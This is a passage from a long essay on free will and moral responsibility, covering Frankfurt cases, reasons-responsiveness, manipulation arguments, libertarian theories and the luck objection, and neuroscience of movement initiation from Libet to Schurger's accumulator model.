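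List has found a kind of openness that is real and compatible with physical determinism, but it may not be the kind incompatibilists wanted. The voter in *m*₁ would have needed a different physical state to choose coffee, much as Lewis's voter would have needed a small miracle to abstain. Unlike Lewis's account, List's also depends on what psychology finds. He concedes that the free will he defends would not exist if the best theories of human behaviour turned out to be deterministic.

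### What people say when researchers ask them

List claims that his account captures a robust common-sense idea of free will. Both sides in this debate tend to claim that common sense supports them, but experiments on the point have given mixed results.

Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, reports two experiments. The first tested whether people without training in philosophy think free will is compatible with determinism, incompatible with it, or incompatible with both determinism and chance. The results suggested that they think determinism rules out free will but chance does not. The second experiment compared people who believe that the mind is physical with people who believe in a separate soul. Physicalists at first seemed to have a different idea of free will, but they tended to misread determinism as the claim that thoughts have no effect on what we do. Once Carstensen corrected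 for this, the difference disappeared, and both groups saw free will as incompatible with determinism.

*Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?* reports contrary evidence. Of 262 participants who considered people in a deterministic world, 66.0 per cent attributed free will to them, 83.9 per cent blamed someone for a bad act and 87.2 per cent praised someone for a good one. Some participants mistakenly thought the description allowed for chance. Among the 163 who did not make this mistake, only 55.8 per cent attributed free will, but 77.1 per cent still assigned blame.

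The two sets of results may differ because "could have done otherwise" has more than one meaning. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, by Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves, separates the conditional ability from the unconditional ability to act differently even if everything leading up to the decision had been the same. When the questions kept the two apart, the answers were largely incompatibilist. Confusion about whether decisions have effects does not seem to explain all such answers, since participants in *Freedom From What?* (2022) who thought determinism excludes freedom generally still accepted that desires and decisions cause actions.

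Other results suggest that many people have no settled view. In a comment on the 2025 blog post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Sam Murray reports that he and two colleagues found participants giving inconsistent answers about determinism. People are much less troubled by ordinary influences. In *What Does “Free Will” Mean?*, Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025) gave 197 Americans scenarios in which something a person couldn't control (preferences, genetic traits, brain function or advertising) shaped what that person did. In all four, most participants said that the person had free will. But an influence can leave other outcomes open, so this is not evidence that they would say the same about determinism.

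In the study of 262 people, more were willing to blame someone than to say that the person had free will. This is the most interesting result for compatibilists, because we would expect it if responsibility does not depend on being able to do otherwise.

### Black's plan

Harry Frankfurt argued for this view in 1969 by challenging the principle that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will make Jones do it anyway, for example by hypnosis or by interfering with his brain. But Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

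If the voter is in Jones's place and supports a cruel motion, she cannot avoid supporting it, because Black would stop any attempt to do otherwise. But Black plays no part in what she does, and it would be strange for her to cite him as an excuse when she doesn't know he is there. If she is responsible, the principle is false, and the Consequence Argument could be sound without showing that anyone is free of blame.

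Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet answered with what is now called the dilemma defence. Black needs some sign of what the voter will decide, such as a blush or a pattern of brain activity, and that sign either guarantees her decision or doesn't.

If the sign guarantees her decision, then something that happened earlier determines it. An incompatibilist will not agree that she is responsible for such a decision, so the example assumes what it was meant to prove. If the sign doesn't guarantee her decision, she can still decide against the motion after showing the sign that she would support it. Black will then be too late to intervene, so she has an alternative.

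Defenders of Frankfurt have redesigned the example to avoid this. In a version by Alfred Mele and David Robb, a deterministic process in a person's brain will produce a decision at a certain moment unless her own undetermined deliberation produces the same decision at that moment. Her deliberation produces the decision without help from that process. Nobody has to predict what she will do, but she was going to make that decision either way.

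Derk Pereboom uses a sign that is *necessary* for deciding otherwise but not sufficient. Adapted to the committee, the voter could decide against the cruel motion only if she first thought seriously about its victims. Having that thought would not settle her decision, but it would trigger Black's device. She never has it, and votes for the motion. Her one alternative was to think seriously about the victims, but the device would then have made her support the motion anyway. She had no idea that the thought would free her from blame, so it is hard to believe that this alternative is why we blame her.

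The dilemma defence is a good reply to Frankfurt's original example, but it works less well against Pereboom's. Pereboom is nevertheless a sceptic about free will. He thinks determinism threatens responsibility because it puts the causes of our decisions beyond our control, not because it leaves us without alternatives. Frankfurt's argument, if it works, resolves the problem of fixity but not the problem of origination.

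### Responding to reasons

If responsibility doesn't require alternatives, compatibilists have to say what kind of control it does require. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the most detailed answer in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They distinguish two kinds of control using the example of a driving-school car with dual controls. The learner steers to the right and the instructor lets her, but he would have turned the car to the right himself if she had tried to go anywhere else. She has *guidance control*, because she steers the car, but not *regulative control*, because she could not have made it go another way. Fischer and Ravizza think that responsibility requires only guidance control.

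A person has guidance control of an action if the action comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. To test the second condition, we keep the kind of process fixed and vary the reasons. The voter acted on ordinary deliberation, so we ask whether, deliberating in the same way, she would have recognised a good reason to vote against the motion, and whether that kind of deliberation could have led her to act on it.

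Fischer and Ravizza set a stricter requirement for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The process that leads to her vote must let her recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones. But it only has to lead her to do otherwise in one possible situation where she has sufficient reason to, and because of that reason. Black's device doesn't undermine this test, because it is not part of the process that actually led to her vote, so we leave it out when we ask how that process would have responded. Determinism doesn't undermine it either, because the test is about situations in which the reasons were different.

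The process is her own only if she has come to see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world, and as a fair target of other people's resentment or gratitude. Fischer and Ravizza call this taking responsibility, and they think it normally happens as children grow up.

Mele objected that the requirement for action is too weak. A man with severe agoraphobia cannot bring himself to leave home, even for his daughter's wedding next door, but would run outside if the house caught fire. He would act on that one reason, so he seems to pass the test, yet it would be harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could say that the fire would set off a different process, but they would then need a principled way to tell one process from another. It would be simpler for a compatibilist to require responsiveness to a wider range of reasons and accept that control comes in degrees.

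This account fits the voter well. It explains why we excuse people who act under hypnosis or from a compulsion, and it doesn't depend on whether physics is deterministic. Strawson's Basic Argument raises the question of whether such control is enough for desert when nobody chose the character that shapes their responses. Manipulation arguments raise the same question more vividly.

### Plum, Ernie and the people behind them

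As De Marco and Cyr describe them, these arguments usually begin with someone in a deterministic universe who has been manipulated into an action, perhaps by brain surgery. The general form is short:

1. An agent manipulated in this way is not responsible, even if he meets every condition that compatibilists set.
2. He does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary agent whose actions are determined.
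3. So an ordinary determined agent is not responsible either.

Pereboom's version has four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He acts on a desire he endorses, the killing fits his character, and he can respond to reasons.

- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists control Plum's brain by a radio-like device. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning selfish.
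- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, as he does now.
- **Case 3:** Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- **Case 4:** Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of the four cases, and that the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does.

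In Mele's example, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and all its laws, so she can work out which fertilised egg, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a person who brings the event about. She assembles that egg atom by atom and never interferes again. The egg grows into Ernie, a thoughtful and self-controlled man who, thirty years later, decides after careful deliberation to do what Diana wanted. Ernie could have an exact twin in another deterministic universe whose egg came about in the ordinary way, and it is hard to see why one should be responsible and the other not. An AI developer who trains a system for a purpose has a similar aim to Diana's, but lacks her foresight.

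Compatibilists have two kinds of answer. "Soft-line" replies reject premise 2 and look for a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) replies to Pereboom in this way, arguing that someone under direct manipulation is not even acting intentionally. This is plausible for Case 1. If neuroscientists produce Plum's reasoning by pressing a button, the killing looks more like something they did. But Diana does not directly control Ernie's reasoning, and he clearly acts intentionally.

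According to another soft-line reply, manipulation differs from ordinary determinism because a manipulator has plans for the victim, whereas the past and the laws of nature have none. People do respond to this difference. In their first experiment, Murray and Lombrozo confirmed earlier findings that people hold an agent less responsible if someone else manipulated him. But the reply has trouble with cases in which a natural force has the same effect as a manipulator. If a freak electrical storm had altered Plum's brain exactly as the neuroscientists did, he would seem no more responsible, although nobody had planned it. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses this standard problem and some new ones.

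"Hard-line" replies reject premise 1. Michael McKenna, who named both kinds of reply, suggests taking Pereboom's cases in reverse, starting with Case 4. We can't assume at the outset that Plum is not responsible in Case 4, since that is what the dispute is about. If no difference between neighbouring cases matters, we shouldn't be confident that he is not responsible in Case 1 either. Pereboom answers that we ordinarily overlook the hidden causes of what people do, and that Case 1 helps by making them visible.

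There is no special reason to prefer either order of the cases. The hard line is easier to accept for Ernie than for Plum in Case 1. Ernie has every capacity that his twin has, and his decision depends on his own assessment of the reasons. Diana shares the blame for anything terrible he does, but her guilt doesn't have to reduce his. It is still hard to accept that Ernie deserves to suffer for an act that Diana arranged before he was born. A compatibilist who can't accept that can still say that Ernie controlled what he did, and that other people may criticise him, demand an apology and restrain him if he is dangerous.

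## Can a choice that is not determined start a movement?

Libertarians think that Ernie is not free, and that the voter would not be free in a deterministic world either, usually because they accept the Consequence Argument. They need some choices to be undetermined, and noise in the brain may make them so. But a choice that merely happened by chance would be no more the voter's own than a muscle spasm, so a libertarian has to explain what makes an undetermined choice hers and how it lifts her arm off the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* groups the answers by what, if anything, causes the choice.

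### An act without a cause

On a noncausal theory, a volition, or act of will, makes the voter's arm rise, but the volition itself need not have a cause. Carl Ginet holds that the volition is her act because it feels to her as if she is directly making it happen. He stresses the "as if" because he doesn't think people literally cause their volitions. He wants no cause at all because he thinks a cause that left the outcome open would make it a matter of luck whether she acted.

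A feeling is a weak basis for control. Ginet grants that someone could produce an event with the same feel by stimulating a person's brain when she had no relevant desire or intention. That event would hardly be something she did. Hugh McCann treats a volition's active character as basic, but this doesn't explain what the stimulated event lacks.

Noncausal theorists also have to explain how a person acts for one reason and not another. In an example adapted from Ginet, a woman wants to get her glasses from a room where her friend is asleep. She would also like to wake him for his company, although she knows he needs the sleep. She goes in. According to Ginet, she acts on her desire for the glasses if she had that desire beforehand and, as she goes in, remembers it and intends her entry to satisfy it. If she doesn't also intend her entry to satisfy her desire to wake him, she isn't acting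 on that desire.

This meets Davidson's Challenge without using causes, but it gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose that she went through the door only because she wanted company, and that wanting the glasses played no part in causing her to go. Then it is hard to believe that she went in for the glasses, whatever she intended. She must also have had a reason for forming that intention, and explaining it in the same way would require another intention, and so on.

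Some noncausal theorists hold that free acts *must* be uncaused, and ordinary behaviour counts against them. Suppose Tony goes to buy a chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. If she hadn't asked, he would have stayed at home, and if she had wanted carrot cake, he would have bought that. Her request looks like a cause by any usual test. The voter's decision depends in the same way on the chair's call and on what the voter has read about the motion. So if only uncaused acts are free, people rarely or never act freely.

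### Reasons that leave the choice open

On event-causal theories, a choice that is not determined still has causes. The simplest version takes a compatibilist account of control and adds the requirement that the voter's reasons cause her decision without guaranteeing it. Until she decides, there is some chance that she will decide differently. Once she has decided, her decision causes her arm to rise, just as it does on the causal theory of action.

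Alfred Mele has worked out an account of undetermined choice in which chance affects only which considerations come to mind while an agent deliberates. Her judgement about them can then determine her decision. This protects her control at the moment of choice, but by then events that were not up to her have settled what she will do, which is what incompatibilists object to in determinism.

Most event-causal libertarians therefore put the chance in the decision itself. Robert Kane imagines a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley while hurrying to an important meeting. She has moral reasons to stop and help and career reasons to go on. Kane thinks that she makes an effort towards each choice, and that the two efforts are competing processes in her brain. Each disturbs the other, and the disturbance magnifies chance events in single neurons until it is undetermined which process will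 win. Whether she stops or goes on, her reasons for doing so caused her choice.

Kane calls such choices self-forming. He allows that a person's character may determine many of her later choices, but holds that she is still ultimately responsible for them if her own undetermined choices helped to form that character. His answer to the origination worry is that the causes of what she does lead back to free choices within her own life, and not only to things outside it.

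Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, gives a simpler account. He starts with what he calls torn decisions, in which a person has reasons for several options, feels torn about which is best, and decides without resolving the conflict. Ralph's choice of chocolate pie over apple pie counts if he was completely undecided. Taking one of ten identical cans of soup from a shelf doesn't count, because nobody feels torn about it.

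For Ralph's choice between two pies to be free, Balaguer requires that both options be about equally likely at the moment of choice, given the complete state of the world and all the laws. He also requires that nothing outside Ralph's conscious reasons and thought significantly influence which pie he picks. Earlier causes may still guarantee that Ralph will choose now and that he will pick one of these two pies. If an unconscious compulsion shifts the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, Balaguer counts the choice as only partly free.

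### The person as the cause

Roderick Chisholm defended agent causation in "Human Freedom and the Self" (1964). He borrowed Aristotle's example of a man who moves his hand, which moves a staff, which moves a stone. The staff's movement is an event that causes another event, the stone's movement. But Chisholm thought that the series starts when the man himself causes an event in his brain. On his view, the voter, who needn't know anything about neurons, causes a neural event that makes her arm rise, and no earlier event causes her to cause it.

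In Timothy O'Connor's slightly different version, a decision *is* the person's causing an intention to arise in herself. Her desire for the motion to pass can explain the decision without causing anything. It does so if she already had the desire, believed that voting would help to satisfy it, and caused an intention to vote in order to satisfy it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this account with the example of a brush fire. If a drought explains why lightning started the fire, that is because the dryness helped to cause it, not because the fire has some feature that refers back to the drought. It would be strange if reasons explained decisions in a way found nowhere else in nature. Randolph Clarke avoids the problem by holding that the voter and her reasons both cause her decision. The reasons do not determine it, and it occurs only if she causes it too.

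Even some supporters of agent causation have found it mysterious. We say that the sun causes sunburn, but most philosophers take this to be shorthand for causation by events, such as radiation reaching the skin. A growing number now argue that things themselves are basic causes throughout nature. That would make the voter less of an exception. But an electron could then also be an undetermined source of what it does, so being such a source would not be enough for free will.

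### Replaying the vote a thousand times

Peter van Inwagen believes in free will, but thinks chance is as hard to reconcile with it as determinism is. He imagines that Alice is about to lie or tell the truth, and that her choice is undetermined. Many times over, God returns the universe to its exact state just before she chose and lets it run forward again. He imagines that she tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times, figures quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism*. If the voter is evenly torn, a thousand replays of her decision should likewise produce about 500 votes for the motion, and usually between 470 and 530.

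Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen’s criticism of agent-causal theories*, sets out the argument step by step. For the voter, it runs as follows.

1. Just before the next replay, it is a matter of chance whether her arm will go up in it.
2. If it is a matter of chance in that replay, it was a matter of chance the first time too.
3. What happened the first time doesn't depend on God's decision to replay it later.
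4. So her actual vote was a matter of chance, and was not free.

Her character, her reasons and everything she thought about the motion are the same at the start of every replay. None of them can explain why her arm goes up in half the replays and stays down in the rest, so it is hard to say what she settled.

Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined choices from outcomes that someone has openly randomised. Nobody thinks a computer program has free will just because it draws a random number. Moore, in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, describes a series of Shabo's cases. In the first, a particle swerves by chance in a remote part of space, and a receiver in Alice's brain uses the result to make her intend to lie or tell the truth. Then the particle is inside a device in her head. Next,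 the device picks up chance activity in her own brain and passes it to the pathways that form intentions. In the final case there is no device, only the ordinary chance activity of her neurons. Her choice is plainly not up to her in the first case, and no later change seems to make it up to her.

Christopher Franklin thinks the last step does, because only then do Alice's own reasons cause her intention. Moore answers that the device could act earlier, on her deliberation, by suddenly making her reasons for lying appeal to her more. Those reasons would then cause her to lie, but the device would still have settled what she did.

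The replays prove less than they seem to. Pruss (2022) lists three patterns they could show: the proportion of each choice settles at a figure between 0 and 1, as in an even split; every replay has the same outcome; or the proportion never settles. Identical outcomes would make us suspect that something had determined the choice, and a proportion that never settled would look erratic. If no pattern could look like control, an even split is poor evidence that control is missing. The argument depends instead on its first step, which treats anything that earlier conditions leave open as a matter of chance.

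### Two efforts, one of which succeeds

Kane argues that the businesswoman's effort is indeterminate, much as a particle's position can be, so no replay could contain exactly the same effort. Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji reply that the problem is just as bad if the replays are only as similar as possible.

Kane's better reply is that a risk of failure doesn't cancel responsibility for success. If a man hits a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it, he may well be responsible if it breaks, even if it was undetermined whether it would. The businesswoman is trying both to choose to help and to choose to go to her meeting, so in every replay she succeeds in something she was trying to do.

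It is not clear that anyone makes two such efforts. People try to make up their minds, but trying to make one particular choice is harder to understand, and trying to make two incompatible choices at once seems irrational. The comparison also fails to show that the businesswoman is responsible unless her efforts are free, because we hold the man responsible for the broken table on the assumption that he was free when he hit it. Kane says her efforts come from a character that her earlier free choices helped to shape, but those choices also came from efforts, and the series leads back to early childhood.

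Mele suggests that a person can have a small amount of responsibility for a choice that is not determined. A young boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves some credit, even if there was a chance until the last moment that he would snatch it. A person could become more responsible over a lifetime as her choices changed the odds of later ones. The example is appealing, but even a small amount of responsibility needs an explanation, just as a large amount does.

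Kane has shown that the businesswoman's choice need not be an accident, since she was aiming at both outcomes, but not that she settles which one she gets. That depends partly on whether certain neurons fire, which Kane accepts she doesn't control. He answers that she needs control only over the larger process, since nobody performs an ordinary action by managing neurons one at a time. But the larger process includes both efforts, so his answer doesn't explain how she controls which of them succeeds.

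### What a torn person would do

Balaguer thinks libertarians should expect the even split. He writes that Ralph's choosing differently in different replays seems to be "exactly what he would do if he was torn". Ralph makes the choice in each replay. If nothing outside his conscious reasons sways his choice, his own conscious decision settles which pie he gets. Balaguer accepts that quantum events settle it too, but says they are parts of the decision, not events that happened before it.

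Derk Pereboom has objected that this kind of control is too weak. He argues that Ralph's reasons may have caused him to choose, but nothing caused him to choose chocolate *rather than* apple, so Ralph didn't either. Balaguer replies that people might lack some stronger kind of control and still have this one, which he thinks is worth wanting. He thinks whether it is enough for "real" moral responsibility depends on what ordinary people mean by those words.

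Moore compares Balaguer's chooser to an empty car that rolls downhill and hits a street light, with no control over where it goes. The comparison is unfair to Ralph, who understands his options and would have ordered neither pie if he had learned that both were stale. But he could have had that much control in a deterministic world, and indeterminism adds only that nothing else settled which pie he chose.

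That may be worth having, but it does little to justify desert. If the businesswoman walks on, there are still about half of her replays in which she stops to help, with the same character and the same motives. It is hard to see why she deserves to suffer for walking on this time.

### Does agent causation help?

Agent-causal theorists can answer that the voter herself settles which decision she makes. In some replays she causes a decision to support the motion and in others a decision to abstain, so the replays differ in how she used her free will.

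Van Inwagen imagines the replays again, this time with agent causation. In some replays Alice causes the brain event needed for lying, in others the one needed for telling the truth, and nothing about her beforehand explains which. He concludes that which event she causes is still a matter of chance, so adding agent causation has not helped.

Someone who believes in agent causation will reject that conclusion, because the theory holds that a person can settle what earlier conditions leave open. Chisholm admitted that there is little more to say. When he asked how a person's causing an event differs from the event's just happening, he answered that in the first case the person caused it. He added that causation between events raises the same difficulty. So the replays do not refute agent causation, but its defenders assert that the voter has control more than they explain it. We would need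 other evidence to tell whether anyone has such a power.

### Which theories fit physicalism?

Event-causal theories fit physicalism easily. Balaguer takes decisions to be neural events, so the physical state can fix the odds of each choice and causal closure can be true in its probabilistic form. Noncausal theories fit it less easily. An uncaused neural event would not violate closure, but the no-gap argument gives us reason to expect that any neural activity a volition depends on has earlier physical causes.

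In *A nonreductive physicalist libertarian free will*, Moore (2023) tries to combine libertarianism with non-reductive physicalism. Let *P* be the voter's physical state, *E* the movement of her arm, and *A* her reasons and deliberation, which supervene on *P*. *P* is a complete physical cause of whether *E* occurs, but it leaves both outcomes possible. *A* is a further cause that also leaves both possible.

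Moore thinks this improves on List's account, in which a voter whose brain is in state *m*₁ can only choose tea. Moore also thinks it improves on Balaguer's account, arguing that if a decision is nothing but neural events, a person has no control over it because she has no control over those events.

The exclusion worry now returns, because *P* seems to leave *A* no role in causing the movement. Moore first answers that *A* makes the movement an action. A rising arm is a vote only if the voter's reasons caused it, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Moore sees that this is not enough, because a man's deliberation could then make his walk to the bar an action without helping to get him there.

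Moore therefore adds that *A* also influences the movement itself. *P* guarantees *A*, so *P* never acts without *A*. *P* is still complete in the sense that it provides all the causes, including *A*. Moore compares this to a fire that kills someone partly through the smoke it produces.

A critic can object that, once *P* is given, adding *A* doesn't change the probability of the movement. Moore replies that not every cause changes the odds. Suppose a team has a 43 per cent chance of winning a tug of war, and then identical twins join opposite sides. Its chance is still 43 per cent, but if it wins, the new player helped. But the chance stays the same only because the twins cancel each other out. If the other twin had stayed away, the team's chance would have risen, and nothing in the voter's brain counteracts *A* as the other twin counteracts the new player. The difference-making account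 of causation would serve Moore better, since it doesn't require *A* to change the odds while *P* stays the same. Moore concedes that some readers will think the view gives up closure and becomes a form of dualism, in which mental states supervene on physical states but add something to their effects.

Even if Moore has answered the exclusion worry, the problem of luck remains. Each replay starts with the same *P*, and therefore the same *A*, but the arm goes up only some of the time. Moore's complaint against Balaguer also applies to Moore's own view, because the voter doesn't control *P*, and *P* guarantees *A*. Moore replies that the voter's earlier deliberation helped bring about *A*. But that deliberation had a physical basis too, and the series goes back to a time before she could deliberate.

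### Pereboom's coincidence

In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Pereboom set out a different difficulty for agent causation. Suppose physical laws give the neural event behind a certain kind of choice a probability of 0.32. In 10,000 such choices, the event should almost always occur between 3,050 and 3,350 times. But if people settle these choices themselves, the laws don't make them choose one way 32 per cent of the time. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if their free choices still matched the physical odds, for this kind of choice and for every other.

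An agent-causal theorist could say that choices make brains depart from the odds that physics gives. This would violate the causal closure of physics. Nobody has ruled out such departures, but there is no evidence for them either.

The other reply, which Clarke gives, is that agent causation can be governed by laws. If the laws also govern how often people use their power to choose, there is no coincidence to explain. But the voter's power would then produce the same pattern of movements that her neurons would be expected to produce without it, so no observation of her behaviour could show that she had it.

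### What is left for the sceptic

Pereboom thinks that agent causation would give people the control they need to deserve praise or blame. He doubts that people have this control, because he thinks the evidence is against agent causation and that event-causal theories provide too little control.

Some libertarians appeal to the experience of choosing as evidence that choices are not determined. Balaguer, though a libertarian of sorts, thinks intuition is no better a guide to subatomic physics than to the number of planets orbiting Alpha Centauri. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that experience does sometimes tell us about the laws of nature, since someone who feels herself falling can infer that those laws allow falling. But falling feels different from standing still, and nobody knows whether an undetermined choice would feel different from a determined one.

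Van Inwagen argues that people are plainly responsible for some of what they do, and that responsibility requires free will. Anyone who thinks responsibility depends on undetermined events in the brain should be less confident that people are responsible until someone finds such events. Balaguer considers it an open scientific question whether any torn decisions are undetermined in the right way.

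The sceptic therefore has a good case against basing blame on libertarian free will. That case does not show that decisions cannot move bodies, because a decision that occurs by chance can still have its usual effects. The sceptic also still has to persuade compatibilists, who never required the voter's decision to be undetermined. They can point out that her arm goes up in the 500 or so replays in which she decides to support the motion, and stays on the table in the others.

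## When does the brain commit to a movement?

Most of the theories discussed so far assume that the voter decides and that her arm then goes up. Neuroscientists have spent sixty years trying to time the two events, and people often cite their results as proof that the brain decides before the person does.

### From intention to muscle

Suppose the chair has called for votes and the voter is about to raise her right arm. Areas at the back of the frontal lobes, just in front of the motor cortex, help select and prepare the movement. They include the premotor cortex, which is especially active when a sight or sound guides a movement, and the supplementary motor area, which is especially active when people start a movement themselves.

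These areas exchange signals with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. While the voter sits still, the output neurons of the basal ganglia fire steadily and inhibit the thalamus, a relay that can excite the motor areas. When the cortex excites the input side of the basal ganglia, some neurons there inhibit the output neurons, which frees the thalamus to excite the motor areas. Other routes through the basal ganglia increase the inhibition of the thalamus, which helps to hold back competing movements.

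Neurons in the left motor cortex then send impulses down long fibres, most of which cross to the right side of the body before they reach the spinal cord. There the impulses excite motor neurons, whose own fibres run out to the shoulder and arm. The motor neurons release acetylcholine, a chemical that makes the muscles contract. The trip from motor cortex to muscle takes 10 to 20 milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

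A single starting event is hard to find on this route. The premotor areas, basal ganglia and motor cortex form loops, so each affects the others, and their neurons are already firing before anyone prepares to move. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, a brain-imaging study, reported that before a movement, activity built up over several seconds in sensory and association areas as well as motor ones. Someone could call the release of the brake or the burst of firing in the motor cortex the start, but each has causes in the loops' activity just before it.

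The brain can be called committed to a movement once the movement will follow unless something stops it. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, compare this to tipping the first in a row of dominoes. The rest will normally fall, but someone could still remove one near the end.

### The readiness potential and the urge to move

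In 1965, Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people made movements at their own pace, pausing for about 15 to 25 seconds between them. The activity before a single movement is hard to distinguish from the brain's other activity, so they aligned many recordings at the moment of movement and averaged the activity leading up to it. The average showed a slow build-up of negative voltage that began a second or more before people moved. They called it the readiness potential, and for decades most researchers took it as a sign that the brain was planning and preparing the movement.

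*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared the readiness potential with the time at which people felt they wanted to move. Participants watched a spot circle a clock face and flexed a hand whenever they felt the urge, without planning ahead. Afterwards, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

When people reported no advance planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. The reported urge came about 350 milliseconds later, about 200 milliseconds before the movement. To check how accurately people could use the clock, the experimenters also had them time a touch on the skin, and the average error was only about 50 milliseconds. Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act unconsciously, but he thought a person could still consciously veto the act in the time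 that remained.

Libet's finding rests on less evidence than its fame suggests. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined the results of later studies and found them largely consistent with Libet's. But few studies were suitable, and the length of time between brain activity and the reported urge to move remained very uncertain.

### Earlier predictions

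Two later experiments seemed to show that the brain decides even earlier. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose freely between a left and a right button. A program used patterns of activity in the front of the brain to predict which button people would press, about seven seconds before they felt that they had decided. It was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This could mean that the brain had already chosen and the scanner detected the choice poorly. It could equally mean that the earlier activity made one button slightly more likely before the brain had chosen.

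Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) recorded 1,019 single neurons in twelve patients who had electrodes in their brains to treat their epilepsy. In the second and a half before the patients reported deciding to move a finger, more and more neurons changed their firing rates. From the activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, a program could detect an approaching decision with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patients were aware of it.

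But the program learned to distinguish activity shortly before the decision from activity earlier in the same trial. Every trial ended in a movement, so the experiment could not show how often the same changes occurred when no movement followed.

### How late can a person stop?

If the start of the readiness potential marked a commitment to move, people should find it hard to cancel the movement after that point. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a game that *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes as a "duel" between a person and a computer. Each of the ten players could win a point by pressing a floor button with a foot while a light was green, but lost a point if they pressed it after the light turned red.

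In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The experimenters used the recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise the brain activity that comes before a movement. In the next two stages, the program monitored each person's brain and turned the light red when it predicted a press. People pressed the button while the light was still green in about two-thirds of trials in the first stage, and in about one-third once the program controlled the light.

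The players could stop themselves surprisingly late. When the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscle became active, they hardly ever moved, even though the readiness potential had begun more than a second before. When it turned red later than that, they usually could not avoid starting to move, but they sometimes stopped before their foot reached the button.

A trial with a red light and no movement might just be a false alarm, in which the person had not been about to move. To check, the experimenters looked for a separate sign of preparation, a drop in certain brain rhythms. They found it in these trials but not when the light had turned red at random, so in at least some cases people had probably cancelled a movement they were already preparing.

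Other evidence puts the point of no return late too. *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* reports that Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett estimated it at about 130 milliseconds before the movement. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes cases in which people stopped before visibly moving, although a muscle had already become active. These figures may place the commitment too early. It takes time to see a red light and react to it, so someone who fails to stop when the light appears 200 milliseconds before the movement may not have been committed until some time after it appeared.

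### How noise can produce a ramp

Schurger and colleagues proposed that the readiness potential usually comes *before* the brain's commitment and is partly a product of averaging. Their model borrows from research on perception, in which the brain is thought to add up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Libet's participants had no evidence about when to move, so in the model the total depends on a weak, steady push and on random fluctuations. At each small step in time, it changes by

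Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*.

The terms are as follows:

- *x* is the accumulated activity, which starts at zero. The movement begins when *x* reaches a threshold, *β*.
- *I* is the steady push, which represents the pressure to move at some point because the task requires it.
- *k* is the leak, which drains activity away faster when there is more of it.
- *ξ* is a random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve centred on zero, and *c* sets the size of these fluctuations.
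- Δ*t* is the length of the step, here a thousandth of a second.

Schurger and colleagues chose *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.298 because these values best reproduced how long people waited before moving. They set *c* at 0.1. Without noise, *x* would level off at *I*/*k* = 0.22, where the push and the leak balance. This is below the threshold, so the model would never produce a movement. With noise, *x* fluctuates randomly around that level until it crosses the threshold.

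Any single run of the model is jagged, and *x* often comes close to the threshold and falls back. The ramp appears only when someone selects the moments when *x* reached the threshold and averages the values leading up to them. Every run is at 0.298 at the moment of crossing. Because *x* changes gradually, nearly all the runs were also fairly high just before crossing. Further back, the runs have less in common, so their average is closer to the usual level.

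For a process of this kind that has had time to settle, the average value of *x* at a time *τ* before it is at *β* is

*I*/*k* + (*β* − *I*/*k*)e^(−*kτ*).

With the numbers above, the formula gives an average of about 0.23 five seconds before the crossing, 0.25 two seconds before and 0.298 at the crossing. The true curve is steeper at the end because the formula also counts later crossings, while the model produces a movement only at the first. Either way, the average climbs smoothly, even though the model includes no decision made several seconds before the movement.

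Averaging backwards from an event can produce a similar build-up outside the brain. Suppose a town opens a cooling centre whenever the temperature passes 35 degrees. If we average the temperature records backwards from each opening, we will see a steady warming over the preceding days. Many other warm spells ended without reaching 35 degrees, so the start of the warming is not when the town decided to open the centre.

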